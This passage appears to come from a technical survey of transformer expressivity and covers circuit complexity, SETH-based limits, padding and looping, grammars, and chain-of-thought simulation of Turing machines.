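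The construction starts with strings that contain a binary counter. With four bits, the string is 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each number. At each #, a head attends to the previous # and checks that the counter has gone up by one. Each extra bit doubles the number of blocks in the string but adds only a few operations to the check. An RNN can also check the counter with little memory, because it only has to store the previous number.

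The difference appears when the counter restarts from zero many times. The blocks then form a grid with one row per run of the counter. To compare a block with the one directly above it, an attention head attends to the most recent earlier block with the same number. An RNN may have to store a whole row to do this, about a million letters for a 20-bit counter, which is the same limit as in copying.

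To prove the full gap, Bergsträßer and colleagues use the grid to represent a Turing machine, with each row showing the machine's tape at one step. The proof has four steps:

1. They choose a machine that counts in binary on a tape with 2ⁿ cells until every digit is 1. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps.
2. They build a transformer, of size polynomial in n, that accepts only correct records of this computation. The shortest string it accepts therefore has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols.
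3. If a finite automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, because a longer path repeats a state and one can cut out the loop. An automaton for this language therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states.
4. An RNN with b bits of state is an automaton with at most 2ᵇ states, so b must be greater than 2ⁿ. For n = 30, this is more than a billion bits.

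Even for n = 10, the shortest of these strings has about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, far too long to use in practice. Looking up one block instead of storing a row also helps at ordinary lengths, but the theorem does not show how much. The theorem also covers only some languages. For others, the best known method of turning an automaton into such a transformer can make the description exponentially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers are equally succinct and whether training can find such compact solutions.

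A very compact description is harder to check. Deciding whether a deterministic finite automaton accepts no string, or whether two of them accept the same strings, takes polynomial time. For transformers with unique hard attention, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. This is because a small transformer can check a computation on an exponentially long tape, so deciding whether the transformer accepts any string means deciding whether such a computation exists.

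Unlike most limits on what transformers can recognise, this one does not rest on an unproven conjecture. Algorithms with exponential memory can provably solve problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can, so no general and efficient verification method exists for these transformers. Particular networks may still be easy to verify, since the hard cases all involve enormous counters. If attention ties go to the leftmost position instead of the rightmost, the emptiness problem becomes somewhat easier, though the known upper bound is still exponential time with guessing (NEXP). For softmax transformers whose precision is finite but has no fixed limit, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that no algorithm can solve the verification problem.

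### Comparing every pair of documents

Attention compares every position with every other, so its running time grows with n². Linear RNNs and many approximations of attention take less time. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argued that any model that runs in subquadratic time (at most n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0) must fail at some tasks that a transformer can do.

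Their tasks involve comparing documents, each represented as a list of bits that record which of ℓ key words it contains. If the key words are "apple", "tree", "computer" and "ten", a document that contains all of them except "computer" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The network has to find the most or least similar pair among n documents, or decide whether any pair's similarity is above (or below) a threshold.

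The simplest case is the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any two documents have no key words in common. Alman and Yu proved that a single attention head can solve it, with small feedforward networks before and after. One way is to score each pair of documents at −c times the number of key words they share, and to add an extra token that scores −c/2. If a document shares no key words with another, that other document scores 0 and the extra token gets almost no weight. Otherwise, every document scores −c or less and the extra token gets almost all the weight. For 1,000 documents and c = 27.6, the total weight on documents is at least 0.999999 in the first case and at most 0.001 in the second.

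The argument that no faster method exists relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT. This is the problem of finding true/false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which is an "or" of k variables or their negations. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

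A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have contradicted SETH, by a reduction that Williams published in 2005. For a formula with 40 variables, it works as follows:

1. Split the variables into two halves of 20. Each half has 2²⁰ possible assignments, or about a million.
2. Turn each assignment into a vector with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the condition and 1 if it does not.
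3. Look for a vector from the first half and one from the second that are orthogonal. At every condition, at least one of the two then has a 0, so the two assignments together satisfy the whole formula.

With N = 2^(n/2) vectors in each list, an algorithm that takes time N^(2−ε) solves the formula in time 2^((1−ε/2)n), which SETH ruled out.

### After the refutation of SETH

SETH implies the exponential time hypothesis, so the October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis also disproved SETH. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), times a polynomial, for every fixed k, as Computational Complexity reports. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the exponential time hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that counts the solutions of 3-SAT formulas. Both proofs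 have versions in the proof checker Lean. The gain appears only for very large formulas. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables and falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶.

This removed the assumption behind Alman and Yu's theorems but did not provide a fast way to compare documents. Williams's reduction turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into a fast one for k-SAT, but not the reverse. One can therefore directly assume the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) with c log n key words. In November, Chukhin (2026) still described this conjecture as open in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*.

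The least-similar-pair version of Alman and Yu's claim still holds under this weaker assumption. Cosine similarity cannot be below 0 here, and it equals 0 exactly when two documents share no key words. Any method that finds the least similar pair therefore also solves orthogonal vectors, even if it finds the pair only up to a constant factor, since any multiple of 0 is still 0. One attention head also solves orthogonal vectors, so if the conjecture holds, no algorithm can compute attention exactly in subquadratic time in general.

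The claim about the most similar pair depends on longer proofs that build on earlier results about closest points, which Alman and Yu state under SETH. Such proofs usually start from the orthogonal vectors problem, so the claim probably also holds if we assume only that this problem is hard.

The conjecture has less support than it had in 2024, because SETH was the main reason to believe it. Other hypotheses of the same kind have also been refuted. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that finds three numbers with sum zero among n integers in time n^1.9992. Researchers had long conjectured that this took essentially n² steps. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes refutations of two similar hypotheses, about finding fully connected groups of nodes in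 graphs and hypergraphs.

None of these algorithms is known to solve orthogonal vectors faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams name it as one of two long-standing problems on their list that their method did not improve. Their algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two thin matrices, the same kind of product that gives attention scores. It saves time by skipping most entries, but a search for an orthogonal pair may have to check them all.

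Chukhin proved part of the conjecture without assumptions. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the problem when the number of key words is a large enough power of log n. This result does not cover circuits with majority gates, which average attention and softmax need, or recurrent networks, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows.

For recurrent networks with a fixed state, the counting argument rules out an exact solution without any conjecture. Suppose there are 20 key words and the network reads 1,000 documents, each containing a different set of exactly 10 of them. It then reads one more document and must decide whether any earlier document shares no key words with it. If the last document contains the 10 key words missing from a set u of 10, the answer is yes exactly when u was among the 1,000 sets. The state must therefore distinguish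 every possible collection of 1,000 such sets. Since there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 key words out of 20, this takes more than 7,500 bits. If the list of key words grows slowly as documents are added, the number of bits needed grows at least in proportion to the number of documents, so any fixed state eventually becomes too small.

This argument covers Mamba, DeltaNet and nonlinear RNNs that read the documents once, but not faster forms of attention that keep a vector for every position. For those forms of attention, the claim still depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, the claim concerns only exact or guaranteed answers on the hardest inputs, and a fast approximation may work well on ordinary documents. The bound applies to total running time, so a model with a fast single pass could still solve the task by generating enough intermediate text.

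## Graph connectivity: what more layers and blank tokens add

Suppose each node in a graph is a fact, and an edge runs from one fact to another when the first implies the second. If there is a path from fact A to fact B, then A implies B. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether such a path exists. Nonlinear RNNs can solve a version in which the edges come in a convenient order, but in the general problem the edges can come in any order.

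Graph connectivity is L-complete for undirected graphs and NL-complete for directed ones, where NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve in logarithmic memory if it is allowed to guess. A log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot solve either version for graphs of every size unless TC0 = L. A transformer can solve both if its number of layers grows very slowly with the size of the graph.

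### Doubling the length of known paths

Take a graph with nine nodes, A to I, and eight edges, A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I. A search that follows one edge at a time needs eight steps to get from A to I, but a parallel method needs only three rounds. It keeps a table of all pairs of nodes and first marks the pairs joined by an edge. In each round, it marks the pair (X, Z) if it has already marked (X, Y) and (Y, Z) for some node Y.

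| After round | Longest path covered | Nodes known to be reachable from A | How the method finds the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 edge | B | A→B is an edge |
| 1 | 2 edges | B, C | A to B, B to C |
| 2 | 4 edges | B to E | A to C, C to E |
| 3 | 8 edges | B to I | A to E, E to I |

The method has to work from every node at once, because the last round uses the path from E to I. After k rounds, the table covers all paths of up to 2ᵏ edges. In a graph of n nodes, the shortest path between two nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so about log₂ n rounds are enough, which is 10 for 1,000 nodes and 20 for a million. But each round checks every combination of X, Y and Z, and 1,000 nodes give a billion combinations.

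### Massively parallel computation

Researchers in distributed computing also count rounds. Their model of a large computer cluster, massively parallel computation (MPC), spreads an input of n numbers over many machines, each of which can hold only a small part of it. In each round, every machine can do any computation on the numbers it holds and then exchange messages with other machines. No machine can send or receive more in a round than fits in its memory.

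*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that transformers and MPC can simulate each other. A transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round MPC algorithm. The feedforward networks do each machine's local computation, and attention delivers the messages. An attention head averages the messages it receives, so the sender encodes each message with several copies to let the receiver recover them separately. If each machine holds s numbers and the input has n tokens, the vectors need s⁴ log n entries, up to a constant factor. For s = 4 and a million tokens, s⁴ log n is about 5,000.

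In the other direction, MPC can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. The simulation uses one machine for each token and one for each pair of tokens, so it needs about n² machines.

Known MPC methods for connectivity can therefore be converted into transformers whose number of layers grows like log D, where D is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. This is probably close to the best possible, because it is conjectured that any MPC method needs a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell a single cycle of n nodes from two separate cycles of n/2 nodes. Every node has exactly two neighbours in both graphs, so a machine that holds only a small part of the graph cannot tell them apart.

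Unlike the argument based on TC0, this one limits only how much information moves between positions. Sanford and colleagues let each position compute any function of its own vector, however difficult.

### Following pointers through a string

Sanford and colleagues also studied a simpler task, k-hop induction. One hop goes from a symbol to its previous occurrence and then to the symbol just after that. In the string decdbcaba, the a before the final one is at position 7, so the first hop from the final a leads to the b at position 8. The next three hops lead to c, d and e.

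A transformer can find the fourth hop by doubling:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| One hop leads to | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two hops lead to | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Four hops lead to | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

For the third row, each position looks up the one-hop result at the position it points to. For the fourth, it does the same with the two-hop results. The network needs two layers for the first hop and one more for each doubling, so k hops take ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. The vectors can stay the same size however long the string is.

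Sanford and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate results in the construction.

A recurrent network cannot use this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an RNN needs at least k layers or a state that grows in proportion to n/k⁶. The same limit applies to Mamba and some faster approximations of attention, such as Performer. They conclude that parallelism is "a key distinguishing property of transformers", because attention lets every pair of tokens interact independently within a layer.

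The bound is weak at practical lengths. For a million tokens, n/k⁶ is about 244 for four hops and 1 for ten. The limit also depends on the network's reading order. An RNN that read the string from right to left would have to store only the symbol it was looking for, the symbol it had just read and the number of hops left. When it reads from left to right, the symbols it needs depend on the end of the string, which it reads last.

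"Parallelism" has a narrower meaning here than in the section on linear RNNs, because running Mamba with a scan does not remove this limit. Transformers have an advantage on this task both because each layer takes little time and because every layer can look up any position.

### Layers that grow with the logarithm of the length

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers with the same weights, so it can run more layers on longer inputs without adding parameters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that about log₂ n repeats are enough to solve graph connectivity and to recognise every regular language.

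For connectivity, the input contains the n² entries of a table that shows which nodes have an edge between them. After these come n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of X, Y and Z, and then the two nodes in question. The repeated block has two layers:

1. The blank token for (X, Y, Z) looks up the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z) and checks whether both are marked.
2. The token for (X, Z) attends equally to the blank tokens for (X, Y, Z) with every possible Y. If the average is above 0, at least one of them found a path, so the token marks its pair.

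With the layers before and after the loop, the network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

For regular languages, the network combines neighbouring parts of the string in pairs, as in the scan for the shell game. Unlike Liu and colleagues' shortcuts, it uses the same weights for all lengths, so the block has to compute which positions to combine in each round. This requires division.

A fixed number of layers can divide small numbers by using positions to represent them. To divide 11 by 4, the network first marks the positions that are multiples of 4. Position 11 attends to the nearest marked position before it, which is 8, and copies the quotient 2. Positions 8 to 11 all have this quotient, and counting them without the first gives the remainder, 3.

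This extra work makes the looped network deeper. The table compares it with a network that has separate weights for each layer and with the looped network for connectivity.

| n | Regular language, looped | Regular language, separate weights | Connectivity on n nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 57 layers | 29 layers | 30 layers |
| 1,024 | 89 layers | 45 layers | 38 layers |
| 1,048,576 | 169 layers | 85 layers | 58 layers |

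By these formulas, 32 layers with separate weights are enough for an ordinary transformer to recognise any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for strings of up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give lengths of 107 and about 440,000, which ignore the rounding in their formula.) A transformer can certainly handle these lengths, but a cleverer construction might handle longer strings with the same number of layers.

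In "A Little Depth Goes a Long Way", Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to solve connectivity on graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers on graphs of up to 2.1 billion. But the blank tokens limit the size of the graph more than the layers do. A text of a million tokens, including the blanks, has room for a graph of only 99 nodes, which 32 layers can handle.

To test the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on the shell game with even permutations of five objects, using 100 million sequences. They recorded the longest prefix on which the best run of each size reached at least 95% accuracy. Doubling this length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 required by their construction. By their fitted formula, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310.

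Making the vectors longer helped much less. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 permutations. If this trend continued, a 6-layer network would need vectors with about 2⁴⁹ entries to match the 24-layer one. The trend comes from only four widths, but the theory also predicts that width is a poor substitute for depth, because fixed-depth transformers stay in TC0 even if their width grows as a power of n.

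For connectivity, the evidence from training is less encouraging. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs. But Saparov and colleagues found in 2025 that the task becomes harder for transformers to learn as graphs get larger.

### What blank tokens add

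The n³ blank tokens in the connectivity network, which theorists call padding, give it more positions to compute with. This is useful because attention over n tokens compares only n² pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens recognise exactly the languages in TC0. Earlier work had shown only that they cannot recognise any language outside TC0.

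The proof uses a logic that can express "for most positions" as well as "for every position" and "there is a position". A form of this logic that can also count pairs of positions defines exactly TC0. Consider the statement "for most positions i, there is a later position j with the same symbol". For a string of 100 symbols, the transformer uses 10,000 blank tokens, one for each choice of i and j, and evaluates the statement from the inside out:

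1. The token for (i, j) looks up both symbols and checks whether they match and j comes after i.
2. The token then attends equally to all tokens with the same i. If the average is above 1/200, at least one j works for this i.
3. Another head averages these results over all i. The statement is true if more than half are positive.

A statement with k variables needs nᵏ blank tokens, and each level of nesting takes one layer. Neither the number of layers nor the weights depend on n.

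Blank tokens alone do not take a transformer beyond TC0, but combining them with loops does. The class TCᵈ is defined like TC0, except that the depth of the circuits may grow like (log n)ᵈ. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers that repeat a block about (log n)ᵈ times recognise exactly TCᵈ. Their argument builds on the connectivity network:

1. A padded transformer of fixed depth can compute anything in TC0. This includes the simple translations that turn any problem in NL into a connectivity problem.
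2. With about log n repeats, it can also solve the resulting connectivity problem, so it can solve every problem in NL.
3. It can therefore carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory. Such a translation turns any problem in TCᵈ into the task of evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)ᵈ.
4. With (log n)ᵈ repeats, the transformer can evaluate this circuit level by level.

The classes TCᵈ together make up NC, the class of problems that parallelise well. Transformers with loops and padding can therefore solve any problem in NC if the number of repeats may be any fixed power of log n. They cannot solve P-complete problems, such as checking whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent, unless NC = P.

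### Pause tokens in practice

Machine learning researchers had already tried blank tokens, under the name pause tokens. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes mixed results. Goyal and colleagues trained a transformer with up to 50 pause tokens before each answer, and it improved on common-sense questions and school mathematics. But when Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, its performance fell.

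London and Kanade independently matched padded transformers to circuits, using a more direct construction. They assign a pause token to each gate and each wire of a circuit. In one layer, each wire token copies the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the next layer, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires and applies a threshold. Two transformer layers therefore simulate one level of the circuit. The position encodings contain the layout of the circuit, so the network needs different encodings for each circuit.

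With log precision, these transformers also recognise exactly TC0. With a constant number of bits per number, they recognise exactly AC0, and London and Kanade proved that the pause tokens are necessary in this case. Circuits can simulate a transformer without pause tokens using at most nᵏ gates for some fixed k, but AC0 contains functions that need more. The proof lets the weights vary freely with the input length. If a simple procedure has to generate the weights, London and Kanade have a weaker result, which compares transformers of equal depth and allows more than polynomially many pause tokens.

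Two-layer transformers with a causal mask learned parity when trained with pause tokens but seemed unable to learn it without them. The earlier failures on parity therefore depended partly on how much computation the network could do. Even with pause tokens, two-layer transformers may still be hard to train on much longer strings.

### Precision and depth

Earlier results depended heavily on the type of attention and other details of the model. In May 2026, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that most of these differences disappear once there are polynomially many blank tokens. Only precision and depth still matter:

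| Layers | Constant precision | Precision of about log n bits or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | AC0 | TC0 |
| Block repeated about (log n)ᵈ times | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

ACᵈ is TCᵈ without the majority gates. Softmax and average hard attention give the same classes. Vector width doesn't change the classes either, provided that the width times the number of bits per number is at least about log n. Nor does raising precision beyond log n bits. A position needs about log n bits to store its own address, which is 20 bits for a million positions. Real models far exceed this, since a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits.

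Depth can make up for some of the limits of low precision. AC1 contains NC1, so with about log n repeats, even a padded transformer of constant precision can compute parity and solve the shell game.

Svete and colleagues argue that this robustness makes the results more likely to hold for real models. This is plausible for precision and depth, but ordinary models do not receive n³ or more blank tokens. Without them, the type of attention still matters, as it did for the flip-flop. The theorem also does not cover unique hard attention.

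### Grammars

A context-free language is generated by a grammar whose rules, such as S → aSa, each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, and are applied until only letters remain. Examples include balanced brackets of several types, palindromes and the nested structure of computer code. Circuits of depth about log n can recognise these languages, so padded transformers with log n repeats can too. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) works out how many blank tokens this takes.

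The obvious method checks whether each symbol of the grammar can produce each stretch of the string, combining two neighbouring stretches whenever a rule allows it. But some strings have very lopsided parse trees. With the rule S → aSa, each round adds only one letter on each side, so a palindrome of 1,000 letters would take about 500 rounds.

The faster method can also cut a parse tree in the middle. It checks whether S can produce the outer part of the palindrome with a gap, and separately whether S can produce what fills the gap. Every tree has a node where such a cut leaves only reasonably small parts, so about log n rounds are enough. This is similar to doubling the length of known paths, because the method works on the inner part of the tree before finishing the outer part.

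The cost is in the number of combinations. A stretch with a gap has four endpoints, and choosing where to cut it adds two more, which gives n⁶ possibilities. Jerad and colleagues found that some grammars need far fewer blank tokens:

| Grammar | Blank tokens grow like | For 100 symbols | Repeats grow like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | n⁶ | 1 trillion | log n |
| At most one way to parse each string | n³ | 1 million | (log n)² |
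| The same, with at most one replaceable symbol on the right of each rule | n² | 10,000 | log n |

These figures leave out constant factors. The palindromes belong in the last row. Jerad and colleagues note that ambiguous grammars are also difficult for trained transformers, which fits the theory.

In their experiments, transformers with loops and padding often did better than fixed-depth transformers. The largest gains, on tasks such as recognising palindromes, matching brackets of two types and evaluating Boolean formulas, were only 4 to 8 percentage points.

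The theorem applies to a grammar built into the weights. If the grammar is part of the input, the problem is P-complete, and even transformers with (log n)ᵈ repeats cannot solve it in general unless NC = P.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

Almost all the evidence that transformers need more layers for these problems rests on conjectures, such as TC0 ≠ L or the conjecture about cycles. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for decoders with more than one layer. The limit applies to the task of applying several functions in sequence, each written out in the input as a table.

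Suppose a text contains the following, in this order:

1. A table that gives a room for each combination of month and department.
2. A table that gives each person's department.
3. The name Ana.
4. The month May.

If Ana works in sales, the room she uses in May is the room assigned to sales for that month. A three-layer decoder can find it by looking up the name, then the department, then the room. Chen and colleagues proved that two layers are not enough for long inputs unless the network's size grows as a power of the input length. In general, composing L functions is hard for L layers but easy for L + 1.

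The task is hard because the room table comes before the month and the name. With a causal mask, the table's tokens cannot attend to either, so they cannot narrow down the options in advance. The proof constructs, layer by layer, a large set of possible tables that are indistinguishable at the later tokens. After L layers, the last position still has the same information for tables that require different answers.

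An encoder avoids this difficulty because every token can read the whole text. It can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, as in a scan, so it needs only about log L layers. This is also the first unconditional proof that encoders can be more powerful than decoders.

The theorem is weaker than the conditional limits in that one extra layer is enough for this task, whereas no fixed number of layers is enough for connectivity at every size if TC0 ≠ L. The theorem also does not separate any of the complexity classes, because a constant-depth circuit can apply a fixed number of functions in sequence. It limits how much information can reach the last token rather than how much computation the network does.

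The theorem's size limit is also far below the sizes used in practice. The theorem applies when the number of heads, times the size of each head, times the number of bits per number, is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), which is about 1.06 for two layers and a million tokens. A single head with 64 numbers of 16 bits each gives 1,024, so the theorem would apply to a two-layer transformer with that head only if the text had more than 10⁷⁷⁰ tokens.

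Blank tokens at the end of the text would probably remove the difficulty, since all of them can attend to both the month and the name. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a decoder with average hard attention can simulate an encoder of the same depth if it has n blank tokens for each layer.

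## Simulating a Turing machine: what generating text step by step adds

A transformer that generates text before it answers can do more computation in sequence than a single pass allows. It appends each token it generates to its input and runs all its layers again to produce the next one. Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers, but the generated token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can use it. A 30-layer transformer that generates 1,000 tokens can therefore perform about 30,000 layers of computation in sequence. If it were given 1,000 blank tokens as input instead, it would still perform only 30.

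### One token per machine step

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer can use the text it generates as the memory of a Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of states. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way the head moves and what state it enters. The transformer emits one token per step, which records only the new state, the symbol written and the move, rather than the whole tape.

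Take a machine that accepts any string of a's followed by equally many b's. It replaces the first a with X, moves right to the first b, replaces it with Y, and goes back for the next a. When no a's are left, it checks that only Y's remain. On the input ab it runs as follows:

| Step | Sum of past moves | Current cell | Last visit to this cell | Symbol read | Token emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
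| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | a, from the input | find a b; X; right |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | none | b, from the input | go back; Y; left |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | step 1 | X | find an a; X; right |
| 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 2 | step 2 | Y | check the rest; Y; right |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | none | blank | accept |

The transformer gets the current state from the latest token and works out the other columns in a fixed number of layers:

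1. **Find the current cell.** One head attends equally to the earlier positions, with +1 for each move right, −1 for each move left and 0 for input symbols. This gives the sum of the moves divided by the number of positions.
2. **Find the last visit.** Another head searches for the latest earlier token at the same cell and copies the symbol written there. This is the flip-flop's look-up, with a separate stored symbol for each cell.
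3. **Apply the table.** The feedforward network looks up the new state, symbol and move.

The second step is difficult because each position has divided its sum by a different number. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. If h is the cell's number and i the position, the network scales the pair (h/i, 1/i) to length 1. The result is (h, 1)/√(h² + 1), which no longer depends on i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and smaller otherwise.

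The product is 0.949 for cells 1 and 2, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 by only about half a trillionth, too little to show up in a 32-bit number. The proof therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the text. It also assumes average hard attention, a strict causal mask and a slightly generalised layer normalisation.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of tokens

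What a log-precision transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write for an input of length n:

| Tokens written | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only languages in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, and anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the languages in P |

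Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that transformers with about log n tokens stay in L, and they knew of no problem that so few tokens would help with. Li, Liu and colleagues lowered the bound to TC0 in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), using a circuit that tries every possible chain of thought at once. If a transformer writes 10 tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. For each chain, the circuit runs copies of the transformer in parallel to check that every token is the one the transformer would write at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

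There are n^c possible chains of c log₂ n binary tokens, so the circuit has polynomial size and constant depth. With 1,000 tokens, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains. By the same argument, constant-precision transformers stay in AC0. For log precision, Li and colleagues assume numbers without exponents in their theorem because they round after every addition.

The transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the one for the shell game, by writing the state after each symbol, which takes about n tokens. As with parity, this takes as many sequential steps as a recurrent network.

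There are also two upper limits on what a transformer can compute by generating t tokens. A Turing machine can simulate each pass by going through at most n + t positions, so the whole computation takes about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It can save memory by storing only the generated tokens and recomputing everything else, which takes memory proportional to t + log n. A transformer that generates n tokens therefore recognises only context-sensitive languages.

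If t is a power of n, the first limit means that the transformer can recognise only languages in P, and the simulation shows that it can recognise all of them. It can therefore check Horn clauses and parse with a grammar given in the input, which no single pass can do unless TC0 = P. With about n² tokens, a transformer can also decide connectivity in directed graphs by depth-first search.

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use intermediate reasoning of this kind. The fixed-depth limits in the earlier sections apply to each forward pass of these models, not to what they can compute over thousands of tokens.

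### Evaluating a circuit gate by gate

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, each giving the value of one gate. To compute the next gate, the transformer looks up that gate's inputs, which are either input bits or earlier tokens, and applies AND, OR or NOT. The circuit can have any depth, because each token the transformer writes becomes input to its first layer at the next step.

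Each number needs only a constant number of bits here, but the vectors must have about log n entries. The position encodings contain the circuit's layout, so each input length needs different encodings. The construction therefore covers P/poly, the non-uniform version of P.

Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Even shallow transformers did well with a chain of thought, but without one, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five values. Part of this gain could come from the extra training labels in the chain, so they also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. The models with a chain of thought still did better on all three tasks thought to be inherently sequential, and the gap was largest for shallow models. However, the researchers tested each token in a chain with the correct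 earlier tokens supplied, so they did not directly measure how well a model recovers from its own errors.

### Turing-completeness

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic had already proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can perform any computation a Turing machine can. This is compatible with the TC0 limit, because the limit applies to a single pass and their transformer may generate as many tokens as it needs. A Turing machine's control unit is only a finite automaton, and it becomes powerful by reading and writing a tape. Generated text plays the same role for a transformer.

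Pérez and colleagues used a model with a separate encoder and decoder, an unusual form of attention, and position encodings that contain i, 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal removed several of these assumptions but kept hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. It avoids locating a head on a tape by simulating a counter machine, which stores whole numbers and can add to them, subtract from them and test them for zero. With enough time, such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can.

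Each token represents one transition of the counter machine. To find a counter's current value, the transformer counts how often each transition has occurred, as a C-RASP program would. For parity, the machine starts with the number of a's and repeatedly subtracts 2 as long as the count is positive. With four a's, it writes "subtract 2" twice, reaches 0 and accepts. With five, it eventually goes from 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and rejects. C-RASP cannot express parity without these extra tokens.

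Jiang and colleagues show that C-RASP with a chain of thought cannot recognise palindromes, because its counts retain too little information about the order of the symbols. Relative position encodings, which change an attention score depending on the two positions involved, remove this limit. The transformer adds dummy tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, shows where a given letter occurs in the input. For a 40-letter input, this takes more than two trillion tokens, so the proof shows what is possible but does not give a usable method.

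The same paper extends the theoretical guarantee of length generalisation to C-RASP with a chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on primes, division and other arithmetic problems, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. Where their theory predicts success, accuracy stayed above 99% on inputs of up to 300 symbols. On binary numbers without relative position encodings, accuracy fell to almost zero on inputs longer than 100 symbols.

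Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, give a much faster simulation with softmax. The number of tokens it needs is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. It stores positions in binary and finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, one layer at a time, so the attention scores it compares stay well apart. By their estimate, rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 would be safe up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time, so no single network can handle computations of every length.

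### Shorter chains and shorter contexts

A Turing machine is a slow way to run most algorithms because its head has to move to each item it needs. An ordinary computer can jump to any address in memory, and it sorts 1,000 items in about 10,000 steps. A Turing machine can take about t² steps to simulate t steps of an ordinary computer, or 100 million in this case, and earlier constructions generated a token for each one.

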